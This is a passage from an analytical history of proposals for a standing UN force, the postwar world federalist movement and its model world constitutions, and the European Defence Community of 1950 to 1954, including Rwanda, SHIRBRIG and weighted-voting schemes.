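The magazine published replies over the next two issues. Robert Oakley, a former American envoy to Somalia, wanted a small standing force but thought that one assembled from individuals would be "militarily unworkable" without many years of training. He preferred national battalions, with countries taking turns to supply them. He also distrusted the chain of command, recalling that UN troops in the Congo in the early 1960s had defeated the breakaway province of Katanga only after communications with headquarters had "conveniently been cut". He thought that if a small force failed, the UN should feel free to leave without having to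 send a larger one.

Anthony Parsons, a former British ambassador to the UN, took the opposite view of volunteers. He argued that patriotism is not essential, because soldiers in the Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas fight well out of loyalty to their unit. His main worry was that 5,000 soldiers would be too few, and he suggested 10,000. Olusegun Obasanjo, a former president of Nigeria, warned that whole armies might volunteer in some poor countries, while nobody might come forward in a rich country whose participation mattered.

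Two others doubted that a lack of soldiers was the real problem. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought indecision had hurt Bosnia more than late deployment had. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, believed that governments opposed a standing force because its existence would press the Council to act in crises it preferred to ignore. If he was right, the force would have changed the Council's behaviour, which was a good reason to build it but also a reason for the Council's members to oppose it.

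Urquhart conceded in his answer that a force of individual volunteers might take a very long time to emerge. He said he had mainly wanted to draw attention to how hard it was to turn the Council's decisions into action. By then the Council had passed 39 resolutions on Bosnia.

### Rwanda and the standby pledges

The UN Secretariat was already trying something less ambitious. In January 1993 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali set up a team to list the troops and equipment that governments were willing to keep on standby. Each government would still decide whether to honour its pledge when a crisis came.

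The first serious test was Rwanda. The UN had about 2,500 troops there when the genocide, which killed about 800,000 people, began in April 1994. The Council first cut the force to about 300, then changed course in May and authorised 5,500. Sise, who worked in the UN's peacekeeping department, recounts in *Illusions of a Standing United Nations Force* (1995) that nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby and none agreed to send them. The force was still below strength in August.

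The commander of the UN mission, Roméo Dallaire, believed that 5,000 well-trained soldiers could have prevented the genocide. Rwanda is also the strongest of the four cases that Kaysen and Rathjens examined, the others being Yugoslavia, Somalia and Cambodia. They think the Council might well have sent a standing force in late April had one existed. They point to France, which sent troops in June and had some success protecting the south-west. France relied largely on its Foreign Legion, so its leaders may have worried less about casualties.

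The failure of the pledges in May is good evidence that promises from governments cannot replace soldiers under UN control. The withdrawal in April is harder to interpret. The Council already had 2,500 troops in place and chose to withdraw most of them, but these were national contingents whose governments wanted them out of danger. Volunteers would have removed that pressure, but not the general reluctance to intervene after the failure in Somalia. If the Council had still waited until May, even a force that left the day after its decision would have arrived too late for many of the victims.

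### Dutch, Canadian and Danish answers

Three governments responded with plans of their own. Langille, in *Conflict Prevention*, describes how the ambitions shrank from one to the next.

The Netherlands proposed a permanent UN brigade of 5,000, which would cost about $300 million a year after an initial $500 to 550 million for equipment. Dutch officials compared it to a fire brigade, since it would contain a crisis briefly until ordinary peacekeepers arrived. They suggested that a member state or NATO might "adopt" the brigade to save money on bases and transport, but this would have made it much less independent. Most governments opposed both the expense and the idea of any standing force.

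In September 1995 Canada proposed a permanent headquarters of 30 to 50 people. The troops would stay in their home countries as "vanguard" groups, under national command, until the Secretary-General called for them and their governments agreed. Canada promised that the plan would not add to the UN's expenses. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 132 mostly poorer states, resented having been left out of the planning. Pakistan organised resistance, and Cuba blocked funding for the headquarters staff in 1998. By the end of the decade the UN had created only two of the eight full-time posts.

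The Danish plan got furthest. In December 1996 Denmark and six other countries agreed to form the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade, known as SHIRBRIG. On paper it had 4,000 to 5,000 troops, ready to deploy within 15 to 30 days and stay for six months. Member countries trained their troops to common standards and kept a permanent planning staff near Copenhagen. But the soldiers belonged to national armies, and each government decided case by case whether to take part. The brigade would also deploy only with the consent of the parties to a conflict.

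SHIRBRIG's first mission, to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, was its largest. Its member states sent about 1,300 soldiers within 60 days, along with a headquarters and a commander, and UN officials thought they did well. The full brigade never deployed. After that, SHIRBRIG was useful mainly for its planning staff, which set up the headquarters for a UN mission in Liberia in 2003, drew up plans for Côte d'Ivoire in ten days, and helped the African Union design its own standby brigades.

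When the members decided in November 2008 to close the brigade, SHIRBRIG (2008) said publicly that "other forums" were now better equipped to support the UN. Koops, who advised the brigade on its lessons in its final months, blames the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which took the members' troops, and the European Union's new battlegroups, to which many of the same countries had promised soldiers. UN planners had also come to see the Copenhagen staff as rivals. Four Nordic countries, including Denmark itself, pressed for closure, and the brigade shut on 30 June 2009. Only two of its 23 members and observers answered the questionnaire about what they had learned.

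SHIRBRIG shows that better preparation does little about the second vote. Its members were rich, friendly to the UN and used to working together, and they had chosen the terms themselves, yet they never supplied the brigade they had promised.

### The Emergency Peace Service

In 2006 Urquhart, Langille and others again proposed recruiting individuals directly, this time for a UN Emergency Peace Service. Global Policy Forum describes a force of up to 15,000 soldiers, police and civilians, including medics, ready to leave within 48 hours. Lee, in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed*, describes 12,000 soldiers, who would cost $2 billion to start and $900 million a year.

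Robert Johansen, an American academic, wanted the service to collect evidence of crimes against humanity and arrest suspects as well as fight, according to Notre Dame News' *Johansen argues for standing U.N. force to prevent genocide*. The Secretary-General would choose its commander, with the Council's approval. The World Economic Forum's *Why the world needs an emergency peace service* (2015) describes a later version with 13,500 staff at a single base, who would cover the first six months of a crisis.

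Herro attributes part of the proposal's failure to its supporters. They coordinated poorly, attracted too few people from outside their own circle, and had no government or UN body to promote the plan. The killings in Darfur were an obvious example of the need for it, but they had too little media support to publicize the connection. This may explain why the idea stayed obscure, but it explains less about the Dutch brigade, which failed despite having a government's support.

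| Proposal | Size | Recruitment | Who sends it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie's first plan, spring 1948 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Mainly from smaller countries | Secretary-General, or other UN bodies | $6 to 8 million |
| American version, August 1948 | 300 to 500 | Individuals, as UN staff | Secretary-General, at a UN mission's request | Within the UN's regular budget |
| Lie's Guard, September 1948 | 300, plus 500 in reserve | UN staff, with reservists in small national groups | Secretary-General, at a UN body's request and with the host's consent | Up to $4 million |
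| Urquhart, 1993 | 5,000 | Individual volunteers | Security Council | $380 million a year |
| Dutch study, 1995 | 5,000 | Permanent UN brigade | Security Council | $300 million a year, plus $500 to 550 million for equipment |
| Canadian study, 1995 | Headquarters of 30 to 50, plus troops on call | National units | Security Council, then each government | No extra cost to the UN |
| SHIRBRIG, 1996 to 2009 | 4,000 to 5,000 planned, about 1,300 sent | National units | Security Council, then each government | — |
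| Kaysen and Rathjens | 15,000 | Individual volunteers | Security Council | $1.25 to 1.5 billion a year |
| Emergency Peace Service, 2006 | 12,000 to 15,000 | Individuals, including police and civilians | Security Council | $2 billion to start, then $900 million a year |

### Cost, control and size

The force Kaysen and Rathjens proposed would have cost less than 0.2 per cent of world military spending, which they put at about $835 billion in 2001. It looks more expensive per soldier in the field. Only about 11,000 of its 15,000 people could deploy, and only half of those for long periods, so each soldier the UN could keep in action would cost roughly $250,000 a year. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister in 1993, made the same point about Urquhart's plan, since up to half the core force would be out of action much of the time.

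The UN would also have to pay these soldiers even when there was no war to send them to. It has trouble collecting money even for missions its members have approved. By the end of 2008, governments owed nearly $3 billion for peacekeeping.

Some governments have feared that a standing force would become the Secretary-General's private army. Every plan since 1993 has addressed this fear by letting only the Security Council send the force, but that leaves the force subject to the veto. Dick Leurdijk, who worked on the Dutch proposal, said that the need for the Council's authorisation "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests".

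Poorer states have more reason to fear the Council. Because of the veto, the force would mostly be sent to weak states without a patron among the permanent members. Kaysen and Rathjens acknowledge that developing countries are the likelier targets. Their force would also need American aircraft to reach most wars, so Washington could still block a deployment after the Council had approved it, though agreeing would be easier because few American lives would be at risk.

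The objection that such forces are too small has a lot of truth. Keeping the peace in Kosovo took about 50,000 NATO troops. A study that Kaysen and Rathjens cite used UN commanders' requests from 1992 to 1994 to estimate that the UN would need 43,750 personnel to keep 15,000 in the field, at $3.5 billion a year. Kaysen and Rathjens rejected this as more than governments would accept and chose a number they thought governments might accept. They also concede that their force would have made little difference on its own in most of their cases, with Rwanda a possible exception. Supporters reply that a few thousand soldiers who arrive in the first week can do what 50,000 cannot do a year later. That is plausible against militias, but nobody has tested it with a UN force.

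None of these forces would be any use against a state with a serious army, and most of their designers say so. Kaysen and Rathjens write that neither their legion nor its regional reserves should engage such an army. Individual recruitment therefore settles who supplies the soldiers only when the opponent is weak, and a government that breaks an arms agreement will usually have an army. A few people have proposed larger forces. The American politician Harold Stassen suggested a UN legion of 250,000, and The Fletcher School's *Why we need international standing civilian protection service* mentions a 2020 plan for 800,000. The old fear about who controls the force would be much harder to dismiss at that size.

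### Raising troops in 2025 and 2026

The UN still has no soldiers of its own, and the number it gets from member states has been falling. In October 2025 UN officials said that a lack of money would force them to send home about a quarter of their peacekeepers. In July 2026 the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10 per cent less than the year before, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026), which argues that cuts do not help when members fail to pay what they owe. *UN peacekeeping in crisis* (Adebajo, 2026) blames the Trump administration in particular and says the Secretary-General has few ways to resist. When the Security Council discussed the problem that September, *Security Council LIVE* (UN News, 2026) described peacekeepers as "under resourced, outgunned" and exposed to violence they could not counter.

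For its most difficult recent missions, the Council has authorised forces outside the UN's own command. In November 2025 it approved an International Stabilization Force for Gaza, under an American general. Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026) reports that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have signed agreements to contribute. On 3 December 2026, more than a year after the vote, the commander was still preparing to receive the first 500 troops. Slayton's *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says* (2026) notes that the United States had earlier said no Americans would enter Gaza.

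With UN volunteers, the organisers would not have had to search for troop contributors, but most of the delay would probably have remained. Xinhua attributes the delay to disputes over Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that Israel approved only a limited pilot, and did so under American pressure, so soldiers on the UN payroll would also have had to wait to enter Gaza.

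Haiti is a better case for a standing UN force. Its government asked for help against armed gangs in October 2022, and a year later the Council authorised a Kenyan-led mission. Only about 1,000 of the planned 2,500 personnel had arrived by September 2025, when the Council voted to replace the mission with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550. The first mission had the consent of the host and the Council, and its opponents were not a state, but it lacked people and money. A standing force of the size Urquhart proposed could have supplied the people if governments had been funding it all along.

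## World law and an elected world legislature: the federalist movement and its model constitutions

Soldiers employed by the UN would still take their orders from the Security Council, a committee of governments. World federalists wanted to replace it with a world government, in which an elected legislature would pass laws against war and weapons, courts would apply them, and police would arrest the people who broke them. The essayist E. B. White argued for this in The New Yorker during the Second World War. He had lost patience with schemes for making force available for joint action, and wanted a world government "so that action won't have to be joint" (reprinted in *A History of Global Governance*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020).

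### Laws for people instead of treaties for states

Alexander Hamilton supplied world federalism's central argument in 1787, in Federalist No. 15. The thirteen American states then had a common Congress that could ask them for money and troops but could not command their citizens. If a state ignored a request, Congress could compel it only by going to war, whereas a court can punish a person. The new Constitution gave the federal government power over individuals, and the world federalists wanted a world government with the same power.

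If a minister broke a treaty banning atomic weapons by ordering a secret plant, other governments could protest, stop trading or start bombing. Trade bans and bombing hurt millions of people who had no say in the decision. Helena Swanwick had made the same complaint about the air police in the 1930s. Under world law, a prosecutor would charge the minister and the plant's director. The penalty would fall on the people who chose to break the ban, and their subordinates would have a legal reason to refuse orders. Other governments would not have to decide each time whether the violation was worth a war, so *r*, the chance that punishment follows detection, ought to be much higher.

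Cord Meyer, a wounded veteran who had been with the American delegation at San Francisco, thought force counted as police action only if the same rules applied to everyone. He thought the veto made the Charter's enforcement system close to hypocrisy.

The idea reached its largest audience through *The Anatomy of Peace*, a 1945 bestseller by the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves. He argued that wars occur wherever sovereign groups come into contact without a common law above them. As The Spectator (1947) summarised his reasoning, a state settles quarrels among its own citizens by law but follows only its own interest abroad, so seventy-odd states are as violent as seventy people without a government. The reviewer called the sovereign state Reves's "scapegoat", and Reves did blame it for too much. Norway and Sweden have had no common government since 1905 and have not fought, while many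 countries with a single government have had civil wars.

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, was more interested in drafting. He advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, during the war, and in the summer of 1944 Stimson told him to go home and work out how to prevent another one. Clark proposed a one-chamber world congress, with weighted votes and binding powers over war and peace but almost nothing else, and a court whose rulings on disputes would be final. State Department planners had considered a similar world legislature until October 1943. They gave it up because a conference in Moscow showed how little the Soviet government would accept, and because they worried about the US Senate.

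Opponents objected that such a body would take away American sovereignty. William Fulbright, then a congressman, had answered this objection in September 1943 by arguing that sovereignty belonged to the people, who had already delegated parts of it to their city, county, state and federal governments. He added that two unwanted wars in twenty-five years showed that they did not fully control their own affairs anyway.

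### The American movement

In October 1945 Clark invited 48 people to an inn in Dublin, New Hampshire, to decide what to do about the new UN. The journalist Clarence Streit wanted to begin with a union of about fifteen democracies, which would be strong enough to deter anyone else. Clark wanted to include the Soviet Union from the start, and most of the conference agreed. Its declaration called for a world federal government with limited powers, which would control the atomic bomb and have its own inspectors and police force.

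Several groups with similar aims merged to form United World Federalists at Asheville, North Carolina, on 23 February 1947, according to SNAC's archival record *United World Federalists (U.S.)* (2016). Meyer became its first president. The group's founding statement, which PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022) reproduces, called for a government with "direct jurisdiction over the individual" in matters within its authority. United World Federalists was the largest of about eight American world government groups, according to Draper's *World Government* (1949), an article in a socialist newspaper.

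By 1949 the federalists had 720 chapters and nearly 50,000 members, according to Wofford, who had helped with the Chicago draft constitution as an undergraduate. He also writes that more than half of the state legislatures passed resolutions for some form of world federation between 1941 and 1951. PeaceVoice puts the number at 23, just under half of the 48 states at the time. The two may have counted different kinds of resolution.

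The movement's best year in Congress was 1949, when 111 members of the House of Representatives, about a quarter of the chamber, sponsored a resolution on world federation. The sponsors included two future presidents, John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. The resolution would have made it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a federation able to enact and enforce world law. It was easy to sponsor because it had no timetable and did not commit the United States to any particular constitution. The Senate took up its own resolution in 1950 (Pointer, 2019), but Congress passed neither.

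The Korean War began that June. Federation with the Soviet Union, already hard to imagine, became harder still now that Americans were fighting an ally of Moscow. From 1950 the federalists' policy statements included a section on what to do if a major nation refused to join. Veterans' and patriotic organisations accused them of disloyalty, and several state legislatures rescinded their resolutions. In 1952 Congress barred the State Department from using its funds to pay American dues to any international organisation that promoted world government. Meyer had by then joined the CIA, but in 1953 the FBI still accused him of communist associations, and the CIA suspended him for several months before clearing him.

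Support for world federation lasted longer in Japan. Ayusawa's *World Peace Through World Law* counts 231 cities and towns that had declared themselves for it by October 1961, beginning with Ayabe in 1950. More than 120 members of the Japanese parliament had formed a committee to support it. The declarations required no sacrifice from the cities, and Japan, which had lost its empire and its army, had less sovereignty to give up than the United States.

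### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

Albert Einstein was the movement's most famous supporter. In a radio address on 29 May 1946, he said that only a world government should have offensive weapons (quoted in Lopez-Claros et al., *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, 2020). He suggested that the United States and Russia could set up the legal framework together.

He was less willing to wait for Moscow in an open letter to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1947. He wrote that voters should elect the Assembly's delegates directly and that the Security Council should be subordinate to the Assembly. If the Soviet Union stayed out, he argued, the other countries should form a partial world government and keep membership open to it.

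Four Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, replied that November. They argued that world government was a respectable name for the rule of American monopolies, which wanted access to every market. Under capitalism, they said, whoever the monopolies supported would win elections. They said their country had fought off foreign intervention after the revolution and would not now surrender its independence. They thought a world government formed without the Soviet Union would be directed against it.

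In a reply published early in 1948, Einstein accepted that the Soviet Union had reason to distrust foreigners. But he thought it wrong to blame capitalism for every war, and he found it strange that people so opposed to anarchy in the economy defended it between states.

Einstein had the stronger argument on the general principle. The scientists' last point was harder to answer, because a federation of every country except the Soviet Union would have looked much like an alliance against it, especially if the federation had American atomic bombs. The scientists had also identified a problem that did not depend on Marxism. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in a world parliament, just as it had expected to lose them in the Atomic Development Authority.

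### Three constitutions

Eleven academics, mostly from the University of Chicago and chaired by its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, met from November 1945 to July 1947 to write a complete world constitution. The result was Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues' *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948), usually called the Chicago draft. Its preamble makes justice a precondition for peace, so the draft gives the world government powers over taxes, money, trade and migration as well as weapons.

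In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), Clark and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn took the opposite approach. They rewrote the UN Charter article by article and gave the new institutions only the powers they thought necessary for disarmament and peace. A third text, the Constitution for the Federation of Earth, came from activists who met as a "World Constituent Assembly" in four sessions between 1968 and 1991, according to the Union of International Associations' *Preparing earth constitution*. The constitution's purposes include ecological sustainability and social justice.

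| | Chicago draft | Clark and Sohn | Federation of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A Council of 99, chosen by an elected Federal Convention | An elected General Assembly, which appoints an Executive Council of 17 | Three houses: Peoples, Nations and Counselors |
| Voting weights | One Convention delegate per million people; nine Council seats for each of nine regions, plus 18 | Seats rise with population, up to a ceiling | 1,000 seats in the House of Peoples by population; one to three seats per country in the House of Nations |
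| Courts | A Grand Tribunal of 60 judges and a Supreme Court of seven | The court in The Hague, an Equity Tribunal of 15, and regional courts to try individuals | World courts for governments and individuals |
| Force | Federal armed forces under seven Guardians | A standing Peace Force and a reserve | Civilian police, with no army |
| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden to states; open to the world government | Removed from states; a UN authority may keep some for emergencies | Abolished, under a disarmament agency |
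| Amendment | Two-thirds of the Council and Tribunal, then two-thirds of the Convention | Easier than under the present Charter | By vote of the World Parliament |

The Chicago draft doesn't mention atomic weapons, but its Guardians would set the size and equipment of the militias that states could keep. Anything above that level would belong to the world government. So the seven Guardians (the world's President and six members of the Council) would control any legal atomic bombs. No serving officer could be a Guardian, and no more than two could come from the same region. The Council could question the Guardians, but the Guardians would have the final say on strategic decisions and could keep them secret.

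Clark and Sohn worked out more fully how the world authority would handle disputes before they became wars. In the sequence Baratta describes in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, disputes about legal rights would go to the court in The Hague. Many of the worst disputes are about what the law ought to be, such as where a border should run. A five-member conciliation board would first try to settle these. If it failed, the Equity Tribunal could recommend a solution, which would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly approved it. The Assembly could then use economic sanctions and finally the Peace Force against a state that refused to comply.

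This addresses a weakness in the simpler federalist argument, since a law that only forbids violence protects whoever already holds the disputed land. But it also strains the idea of a limited government, because an Assembly that can redraw borders has much more power than one that can only arrest bomb-makers. The four-fifths rule would make that power hard to use in the disputes that divide the world most.

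Glen Martin, a philosopher and the leading advocate of the Federation of Earth, insisted in *21 october 2025* (oneworlddigest, 2025) that the federation must never have an army, because a military contradicts the rule of law. In the same passage he called the transition the movement's greatest challenge. Police without an army can't arrest a minister whom an army protects, so the federation's constitution could work only after states had disarmed, and it could not make them disarm. The federation's supporters have held sessions of a "Provisional World Parliament" since 1982, but no government has to obey it.

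### Who can outvote whom

A legislature that can bind everyone needs a rule for counting votes, and no rule suits everyone. In 2019, fourteen countries had 63 per cent of the world's people but only 7 per cent of the votes in the UN General Assembly, according to Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations*. Clark thought in 1944 that the great powers had chosen equal votes partly to keep the Assembly weak, since nobody would give real authority to a body in which Panama and Luxembourg together could outvote the United States.

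Votes by population would have alarmed Americans too. Fyke Farmer, a Nashville lawyer who wanted a world constitutional assembly to meet in Geneva in 1950, planned on one delegate per million people. His pamphlet *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* gave the United States 131 delegates. There would have been about 2,500 in total if the whole world had taken part.

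Most later designs therefore use a formula that combines several measures. In *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), the geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed weighting each country's vote by the average of its shares of world population, UN budget contributions and UN membership (the same for every state). *The General Assembly* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) replaces budget contributions with the country's share of the world economy.

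A hypothetical world of ten states shows the effect of their formula. One state, Populous, has half the people and a fifth of the world's output. Another, Rich, has a tenth of the people and half the output. Eight small states share the rest equally, so each has 5 per cent of the people and 3.75 per cent of the output.

| Share of votes | One state, one vote | By population | Average of the three shares |
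|---|---|---|---|
| Populous | 10% | 50% | 26.7% |
| Rich | 10% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Eight small states together | 80% | 40% | 50% |

With equal votes, any six small states can pass a law, although they have only 30 per cent of the people. With votes by population, Populous needs only one ally to pass a law, and Rich hardly matters. The mixed formula more than doubles Rich's share of the votes and cuts the share of Populous by almost half. It gives each small state 6.25 per cent, more than it would get by population.

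But Rich can still be outvoted, even when a special majority is required. Oughton's *Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* describes such majorities for the gravest questions, such as asking the Security Council to send troops. They can require up to 75 per cent of the weighted votes, from states with at least two-thirds of the world's people. In the ten-state world, Populous could block such a decision alone because the other states have only 73.3 per cent of the votes, but Rich could not, because the states other than Rich have 76.7 per cent of the votes and 90 per cent of the people. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent would protect Rich, but both large states would then have a veto again.

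The same thing happens in the Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018), which describes a world parliament of up to 800 members alongside the General Assembly. A law would have to pass both chambers, usually by a three-quarters or four-fifths majority, and decisions about money would also need the support of states that pay two-thirds of the budget. If contributions were proportional to economic output, Rich could block every budget. Weighted voting distributes votes more reasonably, and that may be enough for ordinary legislation, but it cannot both guarantee that a powerful state will never lose a vote on war and allow other states to act against that state.

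### Does government need a community first?

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr published the best-known objection, *The Illusion of World Government*, in 1949. He accused the federalists of wrongly believing both that people could create a government simply by agreeing to have one and that a government, once created, could unite its subjects. He thought a police force can deal with a few lawbreakers only because most people already accept the law out of habit, loyalty and shared beliefs. The Americans of 1787 had a common language and had just won a war together. Niebuhr did not think the world's fear of atomic war and some economic ties were enough to hold the United States and the Soviet Union in one state.

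Officials in Washington reasoned similarly. A statement in the 1973 Congressional Record called even Article 43 of the UN Charter futile until an effective global community developed.

The federalists replied that Clark and Sohn's government would need agreement on very little, because it would leave religion, economic systems and domestic politics to the states. They also argued that institutions help to create communities. The European Union offers some support for this, since countries that had recently fought each other accepted common laws and courts before their citizens felt much loyalty to Europe. But national courts and police apply European law, and the EU has no army to force a member to obey.

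The American example also supports Niebuhr's argument more than the federalists admitted. Eleven states left the Union in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government could not enforce its laws on individuals where whole states had organised against it. Restoring that power took a four-year war that killed about 620,000 soldiers. A world government might also have to choose between accepting a secession and going to war, with a member much larger than the Confederacy.

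Niebuhr's argument is strongest against the Chicago draft, which would have given strangers control over one another's money, trade and migration. It is weaker against Clark and Sohn's plan, but that plan also depends on people in a powerful country letting foreigners arrest their leader.

### Arresting the powerful

The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, but it has no police. In March 2025 the Philippine government arrested the country's former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. The court had also issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023. Mongolia, a member of the court, had a duty to arrest him but received him as a guest in September 2024.

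World law can therefore reach individuals when their own government gives them up or has lost power. Arresting the leader of a large armed state would still mean defeating the army around him, so Hamilton's distinction between a court and a war would no longer hold. For this reason, Clark and Sohn made trials of individuals part of a ten-year programme to abolish all national armed forces. A defiant minister in a disarmed country would have only local police to protect him. American and Soviet negotiators took up the idea of disarmament in 1961 and 1962, but not the elected legislature.

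### The danger of a world tyranny

If a national government becomes a dictatorship, other countries can shelter its refugees and sometimes help to overthrow it. Under a world government, there would be no outside country to do either. Immanuel Kant, whom federalists often claim as an ancestor, preferred a voluntary federation of free states because he feared a single world monarchy would end in a "soulless despotism". Einstein said in 1945 that he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more.

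The extent of the danger depends on the design, and the Chicago draft has some alarming features. The President would head the executive, preside over the Grand Tribunal, appoint its judges, and chair the Guardians. If the Guardians proposed an emergency, two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Tribunal could declare it, allowing freedom of speech, assembly and travel to be suspended. The Guardians could then spend money and seek the Council's approval afterwards. If a majority of the Guardians expected sedition in a region, a Guardian from that region would lose his seat unless the others unanimously decided to keep him.

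The draft also included serious safeguards. A President would serve one six-year term, and the next could not come from the same region. An emergency would lapse after six months unless both bodies renewed it. The runner-up in a separate election would become Tribune of the People and defend minorities against the world government. On paper these safeguards compare well with those in many national constitutions, but they all depend on the one organisation with heavy weapons obeying judges whom its chairman appointed.

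Clark and Sohn reduced the risk by giving the world authority fewer powers, adding a bill of rights, and letting the Assembly dismiss the Executive Council. To do its job, the Peace Force would still have to be stronger than any state that might rearm in secret. A force that strong could also resist the Assembly, so limiting the government's legislative powers does not fully solve the problem.

### Why the strong refused

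Powerful governments had the most to lose and could stop the plan by staying out. The Chicago drafters knew this, and wrote in a note to readers, which Ayusawa reprints, that a world republic would require of Russia, "but not of Russia alone", a willingness to surrender sovereignty that did not exist. They offered their text as a "proposal to history".

The reluctance in Washington extended beyond votes on war. Wartime planners had drafted an international bill of rights that would have let private citizens petition the court in The Hague. Law that applies to individuals also gives them a claim against their own government, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that American officials were apparently worried about what the bill would mean for a country that discriminated so widely against its black citizens.

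Clark and Sohn hoped that fear of nuclear war would persuade governments to accept sometimes being outvoted in a world legislature. Accepting this made sense if the alternative was probably annihilation. But by the 1960s both superpowers had come to rely on deterrence. Fear of nuclear war also gave them a reason to keep their missiles, which seemed to provide much of the same protection without such a legislature.

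### World government since the Cold War

Philosophers and political scientists have continued to debate world government. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls agreed with Kant that it would be either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, probably within a century or two. He reasoned that increasingly destructive weapons make independence less safe, and that people and states will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, which only a common state can guarantee. He forecast far ahead from a short historical record, and events in the first two decades have not supported him. Hamer (2019), in *The Evolution of Earth Federation from a Cosmic Perspective*, bases the case on need instead, arguing that famine, disease and war are global problems and so require binding global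 law, preferably made by an elected parliament.

The American movement survives as Citizens for Global Solutions, which cites Russia's veto of a February 2022 resolution on Ukraine as evidence against the Security Council. The movement's members still disagree over whether to reform the UN or start again. A 2024 reply to Martin in Transcend Media Service welcomed the aims of the Earth constitution but argued that it could come about only through the UN and the procedures in its Charter.

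Recent designs mostly follow Clark and Sohn. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* would let the General Assembly make binding law on security and the global environment and reserve the remaining powers to states. The newest design, Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter*, was published in May 2026. Its contributors include María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the General Assembly, and Ann Linde, a former Swedish foreign minister.

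Article 109 of the existing Charter allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council to call a conference to consider such a text, and no permanent member can veto that decision. The UN has never held one. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any amendment the conference adopted.

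## A merged army among allies: the European Defence Community, 1950 to 1954

The European Defence Community was an easier test of whether states would give up control of their armies than any plan that included both Washington and Moscow. Its six members (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) were neighbouring democracies that all feared the Soviet Union, and the United States wanted them to succeed. In May 1952 they signed a treaty to merge most of their armed forces, but the French parliament stopped it two years later.

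### Pleven's answer to German rearmament

North Korea's attack in June 1950 made Western governments fear a similar attack on West Germany, which had no army. That August Winston Churchill, then in opposition, asked the assembly of the Council of Europe to call for a European army under a unified command. A few days later, according to dizie.eu's *Comunità europea di difesa*, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, asked the occupying powers for troops able to repel East Germany's armed police. The Americans also wanted German soldiers. France, which Germany had invaded ten years earlier, could not easily prevent German rearmament, so it tried to decide what form rearmament would take.

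On 24 October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, presented his plan to the National Assembly. In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (1950), he warned that German divisions and a German defence ministry would sooner or later bring back German militarism. He proposed a European army with a common budget under a European defence minister. Countries would contribute troops "at the level of the smallest possible unit", because he believed that putting national units side by side would only disguise an old-style coalition. He modelled the proposal on the plan to pool French and German coal and steel, which France had put forward that May.

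The merged army was an answer to the commitment problem. A German government could promise to use its soldiers only for the common defence, but it could not bind its successors. If German soldiers served in small units scattered through a European army, a later government would have no army of its own to use in breaking the promise. The national contingents planned for the UN, by contrast, would have remained part of their countries' armies.

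The plan was also lopsided. States that already had armies would keep control of any forces they did not merge, so France would still have an army of its own. Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would serve in the European one.

### What the six governments signed

The Germans would not accept such terms and also objected to the size of the units. French negotiators wanted to limit single-nation units to combat teams of 5,000 to 6,000 men. The Germans replied that the smallest practicable fighting unit was two such teams combined.

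The treaty text of 27 May 1952, which the US Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952) prints in translation, gave the Germans most of what they wanted. The basic unit, or *groupement*, was a small division of up to 13,000 men in peacetime, all of one nationality. Army corps, one level up, would combine *groupements* from different countries under an international staff. The *groupements* would depend on the corps and higher levels for much of their supply. A government that withdrew its soldiers would therefore have had divisions that lacked much of their support and had no national corps headquarters to direct them.

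The treaty also ruled out discrimination between members, so France could not deny Germany a national army without giving up most of its own.

| | Pleven Plan, 1950 | Treaty, 1952 | Paris agreements, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest national unit | The "smallest possible" | About 13,000 men | Whole national armies |
| Who keeps a national army | States that already have one | Nobody, with exceptions | Everybody |
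| Executive | A European defence minister | A Commissariat of nine | A council of governments |
| Budget | Common | Common | National |
| Command in war | NATO | NATO | NATO |
| Britain | Invited | Outside, with a separate treaty | Member |

The exceptions mattered most to France. Members could keep national forces to defend overseas territories and to serve in Berlin, Austria and UN missions, along with police and some warships. During a serious emergency in a colony, a government could also take back part of its European contingent if NATO's Supreme Commander agreed. The other members could not veto the request.

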